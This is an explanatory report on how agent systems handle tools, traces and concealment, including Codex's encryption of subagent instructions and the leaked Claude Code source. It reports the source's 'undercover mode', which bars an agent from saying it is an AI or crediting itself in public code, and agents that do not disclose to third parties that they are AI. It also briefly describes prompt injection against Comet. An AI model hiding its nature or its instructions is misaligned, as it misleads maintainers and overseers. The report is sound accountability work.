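# Secrecy about agents, plugins and tools in language-model systems, and what it costs in transparency

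## How language-model systems use tools, and who can see what

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Many products built on language models can also search the web, read mail, edit files, run code or make payments, because their developers have connected the model to other software. A *tool* is a function in this software that the model can call. Developers publish some facts about the tools in their products, leave others undocumented and hide a few on purpose. These choices determine how much users, business customers, regulators and independent testers can learn about what a product can do and what it has done.

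A language model does not access a calendar or a bank account directly. In *ChatGPT plugins*, its announcement of the first outside tools for its chatbot, OpenAI explained that a model out of the box can only emit text, and that another process must follow any instructions in that text. Developers now call that process the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it instructions, offers it tools, runs its tool calls and returns the results. OpenAI's developer tutorial *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* uses the word more broadly, for "the full contract around the model".

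A *system* is a model together with its harness, tools and permissions, and two systems with the same model can differ a great deal. OpenAI's own web-browsing plugin could fetch pages but not submit forms, and its code plugin ran Python without internet access. The same model with a tool that submits forms could place an order.

An *agent* is a language-model system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and calling tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 30 prominent agents. To be included, a system had to, among other things, reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and be able to change things on a computer as well as read them.

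### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee types "move my meeting with Dana and tell her" into an assistant his employer set up. The employer rents the model from a model provider. Another company runs the *connector*, a packaged set of tools that links the assistant to his calendar and mail. Dana works somewhere else and has never heard of the assistant.

When the employee first connected his calendar, he signed in and agreed to let the assistant use it. The connector's operator then issued a credential, a string of characters that the harness stores and sends with each call. The credential and the harness's settings determine the system's *permissions*, which are the actions it may take, whether or not it ever takes them.

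The model receives far more than the eight words the employee typed, because the harness first assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for Codex CLI, OpenAI's open-source coding agent. The prompt is a list of items, most of which have a role that determines their priority. System messages rank above developer messages, which rank above user messages. The list contains the developer's standing instructions, the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask first, a description of the local environment and, at the end, the user's message. The *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. In the meeting example, it might require the model to keep its replies short and ask before moving a client meeting.

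Each tool reaches the model as a *tool definition*, which is its name, description and parameters in text form. One for the calendar could look like this:

```
name:         move_event
description:  Moves a calendar event to a new time.
parameters:   event_id, new_start, new_end
```

The model has little information about a tool beyond its description. If the calendar service also emails every attendee whenever an event moves, and the description omits this, the model has no indication that Dana will be notified twice. Even published samples can be inconsistent. Bolin prints the definition of a weather tool that has "get-forecast" in its name and takes latitude and longitude as parameters, but its description is of weather alerts for a US state.

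The model now either answers the user or writes a *tool call*, a piece of text that names a tool and fills in its parameters. Here the first call would probably be a search for events that include Dana, but at this point nothing has happened in the calendar.

The harness checks the call against the permissions. The employer may have let the assistant read calendars freely but required the user to click to approve any change. If the call passes, the harness sends it to the connector's server with the credential attached. Many connectors use the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard by which outside servers offer tools to language-model systems. An MCP message can be very short. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its latest version, includes a sample call to a tool named "search" with the single argument "otters", plus the name and version of the application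 that sent it.

When the tool returns a result, say two meetings with Dana this week, the harness adds it to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. Codex normally keeps the earlier prompt word for word and adds every call and result to the end, so the prompt grows with each step. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before it replies.

Next the model outputs a call to move Thursday's meeting. If that meeting repeats every week, the calendar server can reply that it needs more input. The harness then asks the employee whether he means this week or every week, and sends the call again with his answer. Supabase, a database company quoted in the July 2026 announcement, wants to use this feature to ask users to confirm queries that would delete data.

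The remaining step is to tell Dana. The harness may let the agent hand this step to a *subagent*, an agent that receives part of a task from another agent. The first agent writes a *delegated instruction*, perhaps "Write to Dana, apologise, give the new time, do not mention the budget review". The subagent follows that instruction using its own prompt and tools, in this case only mail, and reports back when it has sent the message. No human wrote the instruction, and quite possibly no human will read it, though it determined what the message told Dana and what it left out.

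The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. In that message, the employee reads that his meeting is now on Friday at three and that Dana knows.

### What each party can see

The run involved a system prompt, tool definitions, credentials, a delegated instruction, tool calls, results and approvals. A *trace* is the record of one run's instructions, tool calls, results and approvals. The table shows who can usually see what in an arrangement like the employee's, with a different party in each role. An *assessor* is an independent person or body that tests, audits or investigates a system, and the last column covers one with an ordinary account and no special access. The entries follow mostly from how the parts fit together, but a contract or a product setting can change any of them.

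| | User | Business deploying the system | Model provider | Connector's operator | Person at the other end | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Rarely | Yes, its own | Yes | No | No | Only if published |
| Tool definitions | Names, sometimes | Yes, except for the provider's built-in tools | Yes | Its own | No | Those of public connectors |
| Credentials | Their scope, when granting access | Yes | Not normally | Those for its own service | No | Only for the test account |
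| Delegated instruction | Rarely | Yes, if it keeps logs | Yes | No | No | Rarely |
| Tool calls | Often, in summary | Yes | Yes | Those sent to it | No | What a user sees, in its own tests |
| Results | Partly, through the answer | Yes | Yes | Those it returned | Only the effects | What a user sees, in its own tests |
| Approvals | Their own | Yes, if it keeps logs | Sometimes | Answers it asked for | No | Its own, in its own tests |
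| Trace | Rarely in full | Most of it | The model's inputs and outputs, while it keeps them | A log of its own calls | No | Only if someone hands it over |

No column is complete, though the business's comes closest. Bolin's account of Codex shows what the business still can't see. The software on the customer's side determines the tools and the developer's instructions, but OpenAI's server supplies the system message that outranks them. The entry for OpenAI's own web search contains only a type and one setting, so any description of that tool the model receives comes from OpenAI. The model's reasoning comes back as a readable summary plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's server can decrypt. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list that includes another encrypted block. A business could log every byte that passed through its harness and still be unable to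 read the encrypted parts.

The provider sees all of the model's inputs and outputs but might not keep them. Some customers choose what OpenAI calls zero data retention, under which OpenAI stores the customer's decryption key but not the data. A month later, the provider may have no record to show an investigator.

The connector's operator has a narrow view by design. The Model Context Protocol architecture page says that servers should receive only the context they need, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This protects the employee's privacy, but it also means the calendar company cannot tell whether he wanted the meeting moved or whether the assistant was following an instruction planted in an email. A model can still pass parts of the conversation to the operator by copying them into a tool's parameters. The protocol recommends that harness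 developers show users the inputs of a call before sending it, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks.

How much the user sees depends on the product. Users of Codex CLI can read the harness's code and the instructions it ships with for each model, while users of a hosted chatbot see only what the interface displays. Model Context Protocol (2024), the first version of the specification, recommended that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that applications make clear which tools the model has. The later Model Context Protocol page on tools keeps both recommendations, and also recommends confirmation prompts for sensitive operations and a log of tool use for audits. Each of these is a "SHOULD", which in technical standards marks a recommendation, rather than a "MUST", which marks a requirement. A harness that runs every call silently therefore departs from the advice without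 breaking a binding rule.

Dana gets a changed invitation and a message, and she may not be told that a program wrote to her. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents they surveyed do not, by default, disclose to users or third parties that they are AI.

Columns merge when one company has several roles. In ChatGPT, OpenAI is both the model provider and the business deploying the system, and for tools it hosts itself, it also operates the connector. OpenAI can then see nearly everything, while the columns for outsiders don't change.

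### Plugins, connectors and configurations

*Plugin* and *connector* both mean a packaged set of tools, often built by a third party, that links a language-model system to an outside service. OpenAI used the word "plugin" in 2023, when each third-party plugin came with a short file containing one description for humans and another for the model. In OpenAI's example, a to-do list plugin, these were "Manages your TODOs!" and "An app for managing a user's TODOs". The two descriptions were much the same, but a developer could fill the separate fields differently.

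Before MCP, connecting a model to a new data source required a custom implementation, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). With MCP, a company sets up one server for its service, and any compatible application can connect to it. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack and GitHub, among others. The harness requests a list of tools from the server and puts their definitions into the prompt, so text written by a third party ends up among the model's instructions.

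Codex confines its own command-line tool to a *sandbox*, a closed-off area with limits on files and network access. Bolin points out that tools from MCP servers are outside this sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

The list of tools can also change. A server may alter it over time, even in the middle of a conversation, and may return different lists to different users depending on their credentials. Claims about what "the assistant" does therefore need to specify a *configuration*, which is one exact combination of model, system prompt, tools, permissions and safeguards. A single conversation can span more than one configuration. For example, if a Codex user changes the approval setting partway through, the harness appends a message with the new rules and the conversation continues.

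The main forms arrived within about three years. OpenAI launched plugins on 23 March 2023 and has since retired them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023) reported that they were at first available to a "small set" of users. Custom GPTs followed on 6 November 2023; OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023) presented them as versions of ChatGPT that anyone could build from instructions, extra knowledge and skills. Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024. General agents spread in 2025, and the index by Staufer and colleagues sorts them into chat applications such as ChatGPT Agent, browser agents such as Perplexity Comet, and workflow builders for companies such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. Early in 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, drew wide attention. By July 2026 MCP was on its fifth version. The project counted close to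 half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated builds download such kits repeatedly, so these figures are a better guide to developers' uptake than to how many people use a connector.

### What a system could do, and what it did

After the assistant has moved the meeting, Dana's employer might want to know what else it could have done. The employer would find this in the configuration. The credential might also have allowed the assistant to delete the whole calendar, and the mail tool might have accepted any address. A trace of this run might not show either, because the assistant only moved one meeting and wrote to one person.

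What the assistant did is a separate question, and the trace is the first place to look. But even a full trace can mislead. In an engineering post on testing agents, Anthropic distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by reporting that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, the trace of the employee's request might show that the mail server accepted the message, even though it went to Dana's spam folder and she never read it. A complete list of tools and permissions wouldn't show that either.

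## What deployed agents keep from their users

When people complain that an agent "hides" something, they can mean different things. The information may never have been written down. The developer may have it in writing but not release it. The product may hold the information without displaying it, or give the user a copy that only the developer can read. The developer may also replace the information with something false. These cases can look alike to users, but they call for different remedies.

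| Kind of concealment | Does an accurate text exist? | What the user has | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never written down | No | The system's behaviour | Somebody studies the system and writes an account |
| Written but unpublished | Yes, at the developer | Nothing, or part of the text | Publication |
| Hidden by the interface | Yes, inside the product | A summary, with the rest behind a setting | A different default display |
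| Made unreadable | Yes, at the provider | Ciphertext, which only the holder of a key can turn back into text | A readable copy |
| Deliberately false | Yes, at the developer | A misleading text | A correction, once somebody notices |

A user who finds ciphertext in a log at least knows that some text is hidden, but a false statement gives no sign that anything is hidden, so users have little reason to look for the truth.

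### Never written down

In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes searched the social network X for Musk's posts before answering a question on a controversial topic. Software developer Simon Willison (2025) collected xAI's explanation, which was that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that as an AI it had none, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could match the company. If that is right, nobody had instructed Grok to consult Musk, and reading the whole system prompt would not have revealed the habit. Users discovered it from the search queries. xAI then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to answer from independent analysis, and published the change on GitHub.

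Sometimes the documentation lags behind the product. That same summer, Anthropic released two major features for its Claude apps within a couple of days, and Willison found nothing about either beyond short announcements on Twitter. He had to try the features himself to find out what they could do.

The Claude case is less clear-cut than the Grok one. If Claude could call the new features as tools, Anthropic must have written definitions for the model, so some text existed even if no manual did. An outsider usually can't tell whether a developer has no document or is keeping one secret. The difference matters when somebody asks to see the document, because a developer can't hand over one that doesn't exist. In the earlier example, the calendar service emails every attendee although its tool description omits this, so the employer and the model provider could open all their files and still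 find no mention of the extra email.

### Written but unpublished

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat apps in an archive that goes back to July 2024. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) read the prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and valued them as a kind of unofficial manual, but he was disappointed that Anthropic had left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. A fuller copy had leaked a few days earlier, and in it he counted 6,471 tokens (words or pieces of words) of instructions for the search tool alone. They covered when Claude should search, how many searches it should run and how much it may quote from the results, all of which affects the answer a user gets. Even the leaked copy didn't name the search engine, which Willison believed to be Brave, so users couldn't learn from it which company received their queries.

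Almost eleven months later, Anthropic's published system prompt still left out the definitions of the tools inside the chat app. Willison (2026) compared two versions of the prompt in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. Anthropic did name a few larger products that Claude Cowork, another product, can use as tools: a browsing agent for Chrome and agents for Excel and PowerPoint. When Willison asked the model which tools it had, it listed 23. Judging by their names, they include tools to search the web, run commands, create files, look through earlier conversations, find places, fetch sports data and suggest connectors. He considered the missing descriptions "arguably an even more important piece of documentation" than the prompt for anyone who wants to get the most out of the app.

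Anthropic publishes Claude's standing instructions but not the descriptions and parameters of its tools. Outsiders know those only from unofficial copies, namely the 2025 leak and the model's answer to Willison, which gave the tools' descriptions as well as their names. The April post contains no reason from Anthropic for publishing the instructions but not the tool details.

The names and descriptions that the model gave are weak evidence of what Claude can do, because a model can leave things out or make them up. Willison himself thinks it is mostly a bad idea to ask models about themselves, and in its published Claude 4 prompt, Anthropic told the model to answer many product questions by saying it didn't know and pointing to the support site. Repeating the question helps a little, since invented text would probably vary between attempts, but a stable answer can still be incomplete.

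The Opus 4.7 prompt contains a more specific reason for doubt. Anthropic instructs Claude there to run a tool called tool_search before concluding that it has no access to information such as the user's calendar or location, because a suitable tool may be "deferred". This means that the harness can withhold the tool's definition until a search finds it. A model that lists only the definitions in front of it will miss the deferred ones. The list also comes from one account on one day, and a user with other connectors would get a different configuration.

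A model's answers about its own system prompt can be hard to interpret. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of Grok, refused to show its system prompt and agreed, when asked, that the prompt told it to refuse. Willison first took this as a sign of deliberate secrecy. He then added that it might be a display bug, and later that the model might have been finding ordinary Grok 4's prompt through its own searches. He concluded that nobody outside xAI could tell.

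In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products, which implies that OpenAI and Google don't publish theirs for ChatGPT and Gemini. When OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, it described the aims of the mode's instructions in general terms, and Willison had to find the wording himself.

OpenAI is more open with developers, but not consistently. It publishes the code of Codex CLI and its accompanying instructions. But in August 2025 Willison noticed that GPT-5 knew the current date when he used it through the API, which lets developers connect their own software to a model. He hadn't supplied the date, so something was adding text to his prompt, and he asked for official documentation of the addition. A newer API feature lets one agent direct several others. OpenAI publishes in full the instructions it adds for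 this feature, and warns developers that they cannot edit or remove them. Publishing the instructions doesn't seem to have harmed the feature.

xAI's record shows how publication can go wrong. The company put Grok's system prompts on GitHub, and one of its staff wrote that users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do. In July 2025, after Grok had produced antisemitic posts, the company blamed a set of instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend people "who are politically correct". Willison could not find that line anywhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI updated the repository by hand, and he recommended that it do so automatically. Until then, anyone who consulted the repository would have thought that they were reading the instructions in force. Willison's statement of April 2026 leaves xAI out. He may not count it among the major labs, or xAI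 may have stopped keeping the repository up to date.

### Hidden by the interface

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs in a terminal and reads and edits files on the user's machine. It used to print the path of each file as it read it. Starting with version 2.1.20, in early 2026, it printed a count instead, such as "Read 3 files" or "Searched for 1 pattern".

In *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down*, a Hacker News discussion from February 2026, programmers objected to Claude Code hiding the names of the files it read, mostly for practical reasons. One user had often noticed from the file names that Claude was missing some context, and had interrupted to supply it, which saved thousands of tokens. Another wrote that the paths had shown him what Claude knew about his project, and that without them he felt as if he were running down a foggy street. A third thought "Read 4 files" was no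 more useful than a spinner.

A user in another discussion, *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it* (beardyw, 2026), was more worried about damage. An agent that has misunderstood a request may start reading through an entire codebase, or be about to change a file that the user wanted left alone. The user can stop it in time if they see the file's name, but if they see only the number of files, they will discover the mistake from the result.

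Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team answered in the first Hacker News discussion. He wrote that when Anthropic first released Claude Code, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before it went off course, whereas Opus 4.6 often ran for minutes, hours or even days. The output of such runs can flood a terminal, and users also complained about that. Anthropic's staff had used the shorter display for over a month before the release. Cherny said that most users preferred it, but conceded that "we missed the mark for a subset of our users".

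Anthropic later changed verbose mode, which had displayed far more than most of the objectors wanted. The revised mode restored the file paths without the model's reasoning, and the fuller detail moved behind a keyboard shortcut. Cherny also promised better output from subagents in the next release. The default stayed the same, so users who don't know about verbose mode still see the count instead of the file paths.

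Cherny's reply contains no figures on how many users preferred the new display, and one commenter didn't believe him. The complaints in the thread don't show what users in general think either. The main disagreement is over what the display is for. Another commenter pointed out that a count makes sense for a user who starts a team of agents, goes away and judges only the final product, but much less sense for someone who watches the agent work and wants to correct it. Cherny seemed to see it as a matter of degree. He thought Anthropic might hide more as models improve, "but I don't think we're there yet".

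Other coding tools have drawn the same complaint. In *From IDE to Black Box*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's Antigravity asked for clearer displays of changes and a view of terminal activity. The user added that developers learn less when they can't see what an agent is doing.

This case is the easiest one here to undo. The harness ran on the user's own machine and already had the file names, so Anthropic was able to restore them with an ordinary update.

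### Made unreadable

OpenAI's Codex can split a large job among subagents. Until June 2026, a developer could open the log on their own machine and read the instructions the main agent had sent to each subagent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reflects that earlier state, listing Codex's traces as visible, though summarised, with a fuller transcript available as an option. On 5 June, OpenAI merged change number 26210 in the public Codex repository, which encrypts the instructions sent to subagents.

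The essay *Codex Is Still Open Source* follows the instruction along its new route:

1. The main agent's model, which runs on OpenAI's servers, writes a call to start a subagent. The call contains the task in plain text.
2. OpenAI's server encrypts the task before it returns the call to the customer's machine.
3. Codex, on that machine, stores the ciphertext in its log. It has no key and no code for decrypting it.
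4. To start the subagent, Codex sends the same ciphertext back to OpenAI.
5. OpenAI's server decrypts it and gives the plain text to the subagent's model.

Codex's log used to show instructions to subagents in readable text, such as "Review the authentication changes and report regressions". It now shows them in encrypted form. The change covers the call that starts a subagent, messages to a running one, and follow-up tasks. Vaughan (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*, adds that the log still has a field for the readable text, but Codex leaves it empty. OpenAI's developers also removed the previews of encrypted tasks from the interface, so the omission is probably deliberate.

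The developer can't see what a subagent was assigned to do, but the log still shows when it started, which tools it called, which commands it ran, which files it changed and what it returned. OpenAI's documentation also explains how to switch to a running subagent and inspect its thread.

Only some models have the restriction. According to Vaughan, it arrived with version 0.138.0 of Codex CLI and became unavoidable for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra on 14 July, when version 0.144.4 required them to use the new delegation system. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna still used the old, readable one. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that GPT-5.5 also lost its readable instructions for a while before OpenAI apparently switched it back. It adds that some handovers failed because OpenAI's system could not decrypt the task, even when both agents used the same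 model.

Vaughan's example shows why developers want to read the instructions a main agent sends its subagents. Suppose a developer asks Codex to change how an application signs users in and to update the tests to match. The main agent starts three subagents, and the one responsible for a set of tests breaks them. Perhaps the main agent told it to adapt the tests to the new sign-in method and it did far more than that, or perhaps the main agent told it to rewrite the tests and it obeyed. The developer can't tell which happened, because in both cases the log contains the same request, an encrypted instruction and the broken tests.

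The two faults need different repairs. If the main agent gave a bad instruction, the developer could word his request more precisely or tell the main agent how to divide up work. If the subagent misread a good instruction, those changes wouldn't help, and he might want a stronger model or narrower permissions for the subagent. If he can't see the instruction, he has to guess which fault occurred, or run the job again and hope that it recurs. He also can't catch a bad instruction before the subagent acts on it.

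Commenters in a Hacker News discussion of the change disagreed about how much of a loss this is. One called subagents' instructions a weird place to draw the line, since people already let agents act freely on their machines and don't read everything they do. Others replied that they do read the logs when something has gone wrong, to find out what was unclear in their own request. One of them had been about to do that with Sol when he discovered the encryption. The first commenter is probably right that people don't read everything in day-to-day use, but they do when they investigate a failure.

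*Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that encrypting delegated instructions differs from OpenAI's earlier encryption of the model's reasoning and Codex's condensed conversations. Reasoning is how one model reached its answer, whereas a delegated instruction sets another agent to work with tools that can delete files. This distinction seems right, because we need to know what a person was told to do before we can hold him responsible for an action, but we rarely demand a record of his thoughts.

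Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, asked OpenAI to restore the text. *Regression* (Remizov, 2026), his bug report number 28058 of 13 June, describes the change as the loss of a readable audit trail. He proposes keeping the encrypted delivery and adding a readable copy of each task to the local log. He also wrote a working version, which developers can run in place of OpenAI's.

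The proposal would not ensure that a task's readable copy matches the encrypted original, a weakness its supporters don't dwell on. Codex would reject a task whose copy was empty, as Vaughan (2026) explains in a post of 24 July, but it cannot decrypt the original to compare the two. A reader would have to trust that the main agent's model wrote the same thing in both places. A copy that OpenAI's server made at the moment of encryption would be better evidence, though only OpenAI could supply it.

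The workarounds have similar limits. Vaughan suggests instructing the main agent to write each task into a file before delegating it, but admits that the model may not always comply. An automatic record of every delegation is more dependable but captures only the ciphertext. Using Luna solves the problem, but it is a weaker model.

Bolin, introducing Codex for OpenAI, wrote that many of its design decisions are "memorialized in GitHub issues and pull requests". The decision to encrypt instructions to subagents is recorded there, but without a reason. *Codex Is Still Open Source* found no explanation in the change itself, and Vaughan found no official answer to Remizov's report by 27 July. The Decoder mentions two guesses from outside OpenAI, that the company wants to keep the instructions from rivals who would train on them and that encryption lets it avoid storing customers' text. Vaughan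 (2026), in *Encrypted Subagent Delegation*, assumes that the instructions contain proprietary methods for organising agents. OpenAI has not confirmed any of these explanations.

OpenAI uses such records itself. In an account of how it runs Codex internally, OpenAI says that when security software flags something unusual the agent did, its investigators use the Codex logs to help explain "the surrounding intent by the user and agent". A customer who tried the same with Sol or Terra could find the user's intent in the original request, but a subagent's assignment would be encrypted.

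By November 2026 there was still no sign of a general reversal. OpenAI's documentation for the API's multi-agent feature, then in beta, lists an "encrypted message from one agent to another" as an ordinary type of output. Customers can see the message's sender and recipient, a short task name and how much of the earlier conversation the subagent inherited. In OpenAI's sample, the subagent's message back to the main agent is also encrypted. Readable summaries of the model's reasoning, which would have given customers some idea of what the main agent was trying to do, aren't available while the feature is on. The feature works with all GPT-5.6 models, so Luna's exemption in Codex doesn't seem to carry over. OpenAI doesn't limit how many subagents a run can create or how many layers of delegation it can have, so a long run could contain a chain of assignments that only OpenAI can read.

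### Deliberately false

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally made the source code of Claude Code public. Version 2.1.88 included a file that allowed anyone to reconstruct the original code, and Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain company, noticed it and posted the result. *Inside Claude Code* reports that over 512,000 lines in about 1,900 files were exposed, and that people had made more than 40,000 copies by the time Anthropic withdrew the package.

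*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed the exposure. A spokesperson called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said that it had exposed no customer data or credentials. The statement does not address what people then found in the code.

Some of what they found was merely undisclosed. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes a routine that scans users' messages for insults and phrases like "this sucks", and appears to log that the user was unhappy. But two of their discoveries involved misleading somebody.

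The first was "undercover mode", a set of instructions for Claude Code when it works in public software repositories. The part of the text that jamesheal reproduced on a blog bans the code names of unreleased models from the notes attached to code changes, along with the words "Claude Code", any mention that the writer is an AI, and lines that credit a co-author. The person running the agent would know what had written the code, but the repository's maintainers and anyone who later relied on it would be misled, because nothing in the code or notes they saw would suggest that a machine wrote them.

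Alex Kim, an independent developer, wrote one of the first analyses, *The Claude Code Source Leak* (Kim, 2026). He called the mode a "one-way door" because a user could force it on but not off. Scientific American quotes him as accepting that a company may hide its code names, but thinking it "a different thing" to have an AI actively pretend to be human. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine.

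Others read the same file more charitably. A Hacker News commenter who had looked at it thought it was largely about internal information, and AkitaOnRails (2026) likewise describes the mode as a way to keep Anthropic's secrets out of public code. *Inside Claude Code* suggests that Anthropic may want to try out unannounced models, or work with unannounced partners, without revealing them. These motives are plausible, and they explain the ban on code names well. They may also explain the missing credit line, since a credit to Claude could reveal a partnership. It's harder to see why the agent must never mention that it is an AI, since it could do so without revealing a code name.

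The code does not show who used the mode. An ordinary customer would have no internal code names to protect, which suggests that Anthropic's own staff used it, but this is an inference. Neither Scientific American nor *Inside Claude Code* identifies any code change made with the mode on. *Inside Claude Code* also notes that several unannounced features in the source were switched off in the published version. A feature's presence in the code is therefore poor evidence that anyone was running it.

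The same caution applies even more strongly to the other discovery, a switch for decoy tools. The fragment that jamesheal printed adds the label "fake_tools" to a request under the heading "anti_distillation". Distillation means training one model on the output of another. According to the same post, Anthropic's server would respond by adding definitions of nonexistent tools to the prompt, to spoil the data of any rival recording the traffic. The default value in the fragment is "false", meaning off.

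The exposed code was the part of Claude Code that runs on a user's machine. It can show that Anthropic built a way to request decoys, but not what the server did with such a request, whether Anthropic ever turned the switch on, or for which accounts. Anthropic's statement to Nolan doesn't address any of these questions. If the switch was ever on, the decoys could have misled customers and researchers as well as rivals, because anyone who recorded their own session to find out which tools Claude Code had would have counted some that didn't exist.

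## What developers publish about their agents, and whether agents identify themselves

Outsiders know a good deal about Claude Code and Codex because programmers took them apart. Few other agents have been examined so closely, so most people have to rely on what the developers publish. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers had published about 30 prominent agents and found large gaps, especially on safety.

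### The method behind the AI Agent Index

The researchers found 95 candidates with help from language models and kept the products that passed three tests. The first was agency, including the independent tool use mentioned earlier. The second was importance. A product passed if it attracted enough web searches or GitHub stars, if its developer was worth at least a billion dollars, or if the developer took part in one of several industry transparency or safety initiatives. The third was availability. The public had to be able to use the product for general tasks without programming skills, which ruled out agents that companies run only internally and specialised ones such as legal research agents.

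The team then filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all. The fields cover the product, the company behind it, its technical capabilities, how much it does unsupervised, how it behaves towards websites and other systems, and its safety testing. Seven researchers divided the fields by subject, so that the same expert handled each subject for all 30 agents. At least one other annotator reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 discrepancies by discussion. They used only public sources, such as documentation, websites, demos and papers, up to 31 December 2025. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries.

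The researchers wrote "none found" when they found no public information, and "none" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. Most of the gaps below are cases of "none found".

### What developers leave out

Eight of the survey's 45 fields cover safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 135 of these entries. Only 227 of all 1,350 entries were empty, so the safety fields seem to account for more than half of the gaps, though they make up less than a fifth of the survey. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents, and found documented third-party tests only for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex.

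Nine of the 30 agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, such as tests of coding or operating a computer, but often had no published safety evaluation. According to the project's website, AI Agent Index, 13 of the agents had the highest levels of autonomy, and developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those.

A *system card* is a developer's published report on how it tested a model or product and what it found. Four agents had their own card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One passage in the paper counts only two, but the figure is four everywhere else.) Developers of most other chat agents rely on documentation for the underlying model. It may cover dangerous knowledge or the model's willingness to help with crimes, but it can't cover tools connected to the model later. A model that behaves well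 in conversation might still place an order twice if it misreads the reply from a payment tool.

OpenAI's evaluations of ChatGPT Agent cover compliance with its usage policies, jailbreaks, hallucinations, fairness, cyberattacks, autonomy and help with weapons of mass destruction. Someone deciding whether to let the agent shop for them has just as much reason to know that it works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, that its terminal has limited network access, and that it needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout.

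Twenty-three of the 30 agents were fully closed at the product level. For the other seven, including Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the workflow builder n8n, the developers had released the code of the framework or harness. That code doesn't show what happens on the developers' servers.

Ten of the agents showed users detailed traces, including the model's reasoning. Six more showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a rate limit. For many of the enterprise products, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether a customer could inspect individual runs. They also found four agents that can run autonomously but have no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n.

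Claude Code had the fullest safety documentation, with information in all eight fields. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had the least, with one field each. But Claude Code also replaced file names with a count and contained instructions never to mention that it is an AI. A developer can publish a lot about safety testing while showing users less of each run.

### Chat, browser and enterprise agents

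The survey groups command-line tools such as Claude Code with chat agents, and agents that operate a whole phone or computer with browser agents. Most of the enterprise agents it covers are workflow builders.

| | Chat agents | Browser agents | Enterprise agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the survey | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Examples | ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Manus | Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas, Opera Neon | Microsoft Copilot Studio, HubSpot Breeze, Zapier |
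| Typical autonomy, from 1 (the user directs) to 5 (the user only observes) | 1 to 3 | 4 to 5 | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 once running |
| Empty safety fields | 42 of 96 (44%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Typical approvals and safeguards | Command-line agents ask before editing files or running commands | Most ask only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments | Optional modules that the customer sets up |

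The agents that do the most without supervision therefore tend to have the least safety documentation. However, the browser figure is based on only five products, so a single product could change it by up to 20 percentage points.

Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity, had some of the highest autonomy in the survey. Once a user sends a request, Comet works on its own, and the user can't easily step in until it finishes. The researchers found no safety evaluation of Comet, no third-party testing and no sandbox. Perplexity had published research on *prompt injection*, an attack in which somebody plants instructions in a web page or email for an agent to follow, but no results for Comet. Security researchers had already shown in 2025 that such attacks worked on it.

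Published information about enterprise agents has gaps for a different reason. Businesses create agents for their own sales or support work in HubSpot's Breeze by filling in templates. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will build, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model. By default, Breeze requires a person to approve an agent's actions, but a customer can also set an agent to start automatically when a record changes, and that agent can work in the background without approval.

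HubSpot does publish a list of security and privacy standards, including SOC 2, as enterprise vendors usually do. Of the 30 agents, 25 had a documented standard of this kind, but only 15 referred to an AI safety framework. SOC 2 is, strictly speaking, an auditor's report on a company's controls, such as those that keep its customers' data secure and confidential. The auditor might check that former employees lose their access, or that someone reviews changes to the software before release. Businesses have good reason to want these checks before they hand over their sales records.

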